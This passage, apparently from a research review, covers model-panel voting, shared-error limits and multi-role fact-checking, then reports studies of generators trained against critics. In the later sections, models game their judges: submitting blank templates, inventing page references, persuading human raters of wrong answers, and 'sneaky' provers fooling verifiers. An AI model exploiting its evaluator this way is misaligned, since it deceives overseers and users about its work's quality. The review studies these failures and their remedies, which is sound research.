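Liu reduced the number of answers needed by first asking two models and calling in the other two only if they disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy on all five sets where Liu tried it, and on MATH-500 it took an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four.

### The shared-error floor

A jury can flag a problem as doubtful when its members disagree, but it cannot flag one on which they all give the same wrong answer. Liu calls the frequency of that outcome the shared-error floor and derives it from four quantities:

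- *M*, the number of models on the panel;
- *a*, their average accuracy;
- *ρ*, the average correlation between their errors;
- *s*, the share of wrong answers that land on one common mistake.

As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, problems vary in difficulty, so each has its own chance *p* that a model solves it. The chance that all *M* models fail on a problem by making the common mistake is *s*ᴹ(1 − *p*)ᴹ, and the floor is the average over problems:

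floor = *s*ᴹ × mean of (1 − *p*)ᴹ.

To calculate the mean, Liu assumes that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with its spread chosen to produce the correlation *ρ*. If *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1, the mean is the product of the terms

((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*), for *j* from 0 to *M* − 1.

If four models are each right 60% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and half of all errors are the common mistake, then *k* is 2.33 and the four terms are 0.40, 0.58, 0.68 and 0.74. The first term is the chance that the first model fails, and each later term is the chance that the next model fails given that all the earlier ones did. All four fail on 11.6% of problems. Multiplying by 0.5⁴, the chance that all four errors are the common mistake, gives a floor of 0.72%. If the errors were independent, all four would fail on 0.4⁴ = 2.56% of problems, and the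 floor would be 0.16%.

The floor depends even more on the share of errors that land on the common mistake. If that share were 90%, as the Colombian figure suggests is possible, the floor would be 7.6%. Under the formula, all four models are right on only 28% of problems, so more than a fifth of the panel's unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with 2.5% when the share is half.

| Problems | Panel unanimous | Right when unanimous | Shared-error floor |
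|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Liu describes the floor as near zero in competition mathematics, but it was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. Unanimous answers can also be unreliable even when the floor is low. On GPQA, only 3% of all answers were unanimous and wrong, but the panel seldom agreed, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers were wrong.

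Liu read the six unanimous errors on GPQA. Two were correct answers that the grading program had failed to recognise. In the other four, the models had followed the same convention or assumption. For example, all of them gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. A reader who judged answers only by how strongly the panel agreed would have trusted these most.

### What pairwise correlation leaves out

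In Liu's formula, the floor falls towards zero as the panel grows, provided that some errors miss the common mistake. That is too optimistic if some problems defeat every model in the same way. Chen shows that correlations between pairs of models can't reveal how common such problems are. Suppose three models each fail on half the questions, and every pair fails together on a quarter, as independent models would. The questions could fall into four equal groups in either of these ways:

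- All three models fail on one group, and a different single model fails on each of the others.
- No model fails on one group, and a different pair fails on each of the others.

Each model's accuracy and each pairwise correlation are the same in both cases, but all three models fail together on a quarter of questions in one case and on none in the other.

A vote, or any other way of choosing among the members' answers, must fail when every member is wrong. Chen tested 67 models on MATH-500, and all of them missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would miss 2.1% of the problems.

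### Why juries win some comparisons and lose others

The results on juries and majority votes conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used different baselines. Manrique and colleagues compared the vote with the best single model. Liu mostly compared the jury with repeated answers from one model, and acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. In Liu's programming test, the panel's choice was right 90.9% of the time, while the best model alone was right 93.3% of the time.

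When models differ in strength, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone, even if their errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker models outvote the strong one when they are both wrong. Three independent models that are each right 90% of the time would reach 97.2%.

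Chen found the same effect in real panels. Across all 455 possible trios from 15 models, a majority vote scored an average of ten points below the trio's best member on hard questions and two points below on an easier mixture. Among six models of similar accuracy, votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points, ranging from 1 to 5 points depending on how the data was split. Even small gains are not guaranteed. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), none of 4,928 mixed teams was significantly better at numerical estimates than the best team made of copies of one model.

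Models are also more likely to share an error when a question has few possible answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that go wrong in different ways seldom reach the same number. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, and one is often especially tempting. This difference helps juries in mathematics and hurts them on the Colombian questions. The limited choice of answers may also explain much of the 14.3% floor on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options.

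Multiple choice also has an advantage, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess it. Chen gave models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. With the options, at least one model was right on practically every question. Without them, every model was wrong on ten of the 79, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Removing the options makes it more likely that no model is right, but wrong answers can also vary more, and when the models disagree, the question can at least be passed to a person.

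The subject probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker. Models share conventions in chemistry and physics that they have no reason to share in a contest problem. But Liu's panel got only 36.9% of GPQA questions right, while Chen's models averaged 51% without answer options. Differences in the questions or models may explain the gap, as may the grading, which marked at least two correct answers wrong.

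### More roles or a larger model

Developers can also give several copies of a model different roles, or use a larger model. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared these options on 300 claims. Every method used the same short passages, a mix of evidence collected by human fact-checkers and passages about other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

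In the multi-role method, called a Tribunal, an advocate quotes passages for or against the claim and a challenger looks for counter-evidence. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what it was meant to show, and a fixed rule turns the surviving findings into a verdict. If no findings survive, the Tribunal abstains.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Seconds per claim |
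|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, one reading | 186 | 46 |
| Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, one reading | 156 | 123 |
| Small model, majority of five readings | 196 | 192 |
| Tribunal of small models | 164 | 111 |
| Small model, with the Tribunal's verdict replacing its own where there is one | 195 | 157 |

Roles and repeated readings gave about the same small gain at a similar cost. On its own, the Tribunal did worse than a single reading because it abstained on nearly half the claims. When it replaced the small model's verdict, it turned seven correct verdicts into wrong ones. Unlike a vote, the Tribunal records the quotations behind each verdict.

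The larger model did worse mainly because it answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93 for the small model. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the crime and the sentence but not the names. The small model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, and the larger one did not. The total doesn't show that the larger model also gave fewer wrong verdicts, about 28 compared with about 50. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the larger model still gave a verdict on 21 claims, and the small model on 43. A user who considers wrong verdicts worse than missing ones might prefer the larger model.

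An auditor from another company did not catch more errors, although Pavlíček and colleagues had expected it to. Among the claims that the larger Qwen model got wrong, the Tribunal of larger Qwen models was wrong on 24 of the 52 it decided. With Google's Gemma 4 as the auditor, it was wrong on 32 of 59, a difference that could be due to chance. By the simple version of Goel and colleagues' measure, the larger Qwen model and Gemma had a similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the two Qwen models. Both larger models tended not to give a verdict, so they failed on the same claims.

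The Tribunal helped the larger Qwen model most when the Tribunal's verdicts were least similar to that model's. In that setup, larger Qwen models proposed evidence and the small one audited it, which raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186. But the small model had reached 186 alone, in about a third of the time. Testing a possible reviewer on a sample of the work is therefore a better guide to how its errors differ than knowing which company made it.

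The researchers developed the instructions with the small model, ran every model in compressed form and switched off step-by-step reasoning, so these results do not show that larger models are worse fact-checkers in general. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found the opposite ranking in competition mathematics, where using a stronger model helped more than giving each voter a different problem-solving strategy. A contest problem has one definite answer, so a stronger model can't score lower by demanding more evidence than the graders did.

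## Generators trained against their critics

Developers can use a critic's verdicts to filter answers, which leaves the generator unchanged, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with its proof critic. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce more of whatever the critic accepts, including any wrong answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a generator raises its reward without doing the task better.

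### Rising approval, falling accuracy

The critic from the first section passes 95% of correct reports and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose that out of every 100 reports, 70 are correct, 25 contain a plain error, and five support a wrong figure with an invented page reference. The critic passes 4% of the reports with plain errors and all of those with invented references. Suppose also that in each round of training, each kind of report becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the critic accepts it.

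| Rounds of training | Correct | Invented reference | Plain error | Reports the critic approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 5% | 25% | 72.5% |
| 1 | 91.7% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 92.6% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 51.9% | 48.1% | 0% | 97.4% |

One round of training achieves the same 91.7% accuracy as filtering would, which is the ceiling on this critic's precision. Accuracy peaks after the second round and then falls, because the critic accepts every invented reference but only 95% of correct reports. The critic's approval rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the generator was still improving.

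The critic's false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 84% after one round of training. The critic has not changed, but training has removed most of the errors the critic could catch. False acceptance also rises when developers switch to a stronger generator, but here it keeps rising while the generator gets worse.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested which of a critic's mistakes a generator exploits first. They multiplied how often the untrained generator produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In the example above, that product is 5% for invented references and 1% for plain errors. They planted 14 kinds of worthless answer in a small model at known rates and trained it against seven judges. In all 12 main runs in which the model exploited its judge, it started with the kind that had the highest product. The judge's acceptance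 rate alone predicted the right kind in only six.

A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one. It never exploited a judge on easy problems, where correct answers already earned plenty of reward.

### Answers that persuade people

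Developers often train models on rewards that imitate people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models this way, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, and had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

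Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The share of wrong work that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering setup, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that the judges wrote.

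*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, describes serious problems with this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model never saw the story. The generator had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll reran one question-answering setup with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

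Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real judges often lack time to read long documents. The rerun covered one of three setups and had no human judges, so it does not overturn the result for programs, though the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The original experiment is decent evidence of what happens when neither the generator nor the critic has enough information to recognise a right answer, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training makes models misleading.

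### Answers that exploit AI judges

The evidence from AI judges is stronger. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions. A judge marked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models marked the same answers without affecting the training.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. When the generator started to earn credit for a criterion it had previously missed, the whole panel rejected that credit 39% of the time early in the medical training and 65% of the time by the end. With a stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give credit when a criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one.

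A better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's when they judged overall quality without them. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness.

Some exploits are much cruder. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes how a generator exploited a judge that compared its research ideas with the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to submit a template with the idea left blank, and the judge filled in the idea from the abstract and awarded full marks. The average reward rose from near zero to nearly 1. The researchers discovered this by reading the outputs that had earned full marks.

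### RLAC: checking one suspected fault

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, let the critic choose what to check but not whether the output passes. RLAC stands for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. For a biography, training works as follows:

1. The generator writes the biography.
2. The critic names the claim it considers most likely to be false and the sentence that contains it.
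3. A validator confirms that the sentence really makes the claim and then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it is true, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.

In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic wrongly denied that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected to a claim that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, because the prayer took place in a church hall. The validator acts as a meta-critic and has evidence that the critic lacks.

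This method needs fewer checks because a biography is fully correct only if every claim in it is true. If each true claim scores 1 and each false claim scores 0, the biography's score is that of its lowest-scoring claim. Checking that claim would be enough, but identifying it with certainty requires checking them all, so the critic makes an informed guess about which claim it is. If three of thirty claims are false, a random check finds one of them 10% of the time. The critic has to beat that rate to be worth training.

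An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts. In each round, the generator wrote ten biographies of each of 120 people, and the critic named four claims per biography, which makes 4,800 checks. Checking every fact would take about 36,000.

Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, and with ArmoRM, a fixed reward model that doesn't look anything up. They tested Qwen3-8B on 50 new people.

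| Training method | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share of facts that are true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than FactTune-FS and needed less than a fifth of the checks. It also led on medical topics, with 95.5% of facts true compared with 94.5%. However, the tool that scored the biographies in the test was also the validator in training, so some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from learning that tool's mistakes. The comparison with FactTune-FS is fairer because that method trained with the same tool.

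For code, the critic proposes a test input on which the program may fail, and the validator compares the program's output on that input with a reference solution's. Averaged over several benchmarks, RLAC raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on a fixed set of tests reached 55.9 and training with a reward model reached 55.3. RLAC's lead in accuracy is small. Its main benefit is that it used only 2,000 problems and 192,000 test runs, compared with about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million runs for the fixed tests.

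### What happens without the validator or the training

When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of true facts in biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B fell to 60.7%, just below the untrained model's 61.9%.

With a frozen critic, 82.5% of the facts in the generator's biographies were true, compared with 81.7% when the critic kept learning. The generator achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 true facts per biography on average instead of 21.6. In coding, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's stayed above 39%. The final programs differed less. On HumanEval, the generator scored 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

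### Prover-verifier games

OpenAI had tried retraining the critic in an earlier experiment with a different aim, which was to produce solutions that people can check easily. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which used school mathematics problems with known answers. One large model, the prover, played two roles. In its helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

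In every round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, and then trained the prover against it. Each verifier learned from wrong solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. Larger verifiers were harder to fool, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

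Kirchner and colleagues also had people judge solutions in 45 seconds each. A prover trained only to reach correct answers became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. When the researchers trained with the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and much more often correct, though less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

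The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot, though this was found in a pilot study with design flaws. In another version, the prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. Retraining also made this verifier harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

### A critic that argues before a judge

The prover-verifier game needs known answers, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that used known answers only to measure the results. A generator solved hard mathematics problems, a critic argued against each solution, and a weaker, fixed model judged whether the answer was right. One model played both generator and critic. If the judge sided with the generator in six of eight votes, the generator earned 0.75 and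 the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in the table of council reports. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. It also stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. The debating model's learning rate was a quarter of the usual one, which may have delayed some of the reward hacking but does not obviously explain the higher peak.

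The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, its objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. RLAC's critic has less opportunity to exploit its validator, because the validator looks up the claim instead of weighing an argument.

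### A few known answers

An outside check can help even if it covers only a small part of the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a generator was rewarded based on an evaluator model's answers to questions about the generator's work. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the generator had learned to get wrong solutions approved. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

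A lenient checker is particularly dangerous. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared an exact checking program with deliberately degraded versions of it. Training on one over-lenient version lowered the true reward in every replication run, and the generator exploited another even more.

### Credit for "I don't know"

Another remedy is to reward admitting ignorance more than bluffing. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the judge is more likely than not to accept the answer.

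With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer everything. One of them, Llama, gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when an answer key set the rewards. A strict judge made Llama too reluctant to answer. The judge rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked that reply, it gave the correct capital 94% of the time. A majority vote of five judges was nearly as harmful, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

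A judge's mistakes about individual answers did much less harm. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, and little of the effect carried over to others. Habits of style did spread, and when a judge rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

Yue and Vance got better results without a judge. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" where the samples disagreed. On new questions, this came within 0.2 points out of 100, on average, of training with the answer key, and the models still answered about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they knew. The method teaches a model to act on its own uncertainty, so it cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.
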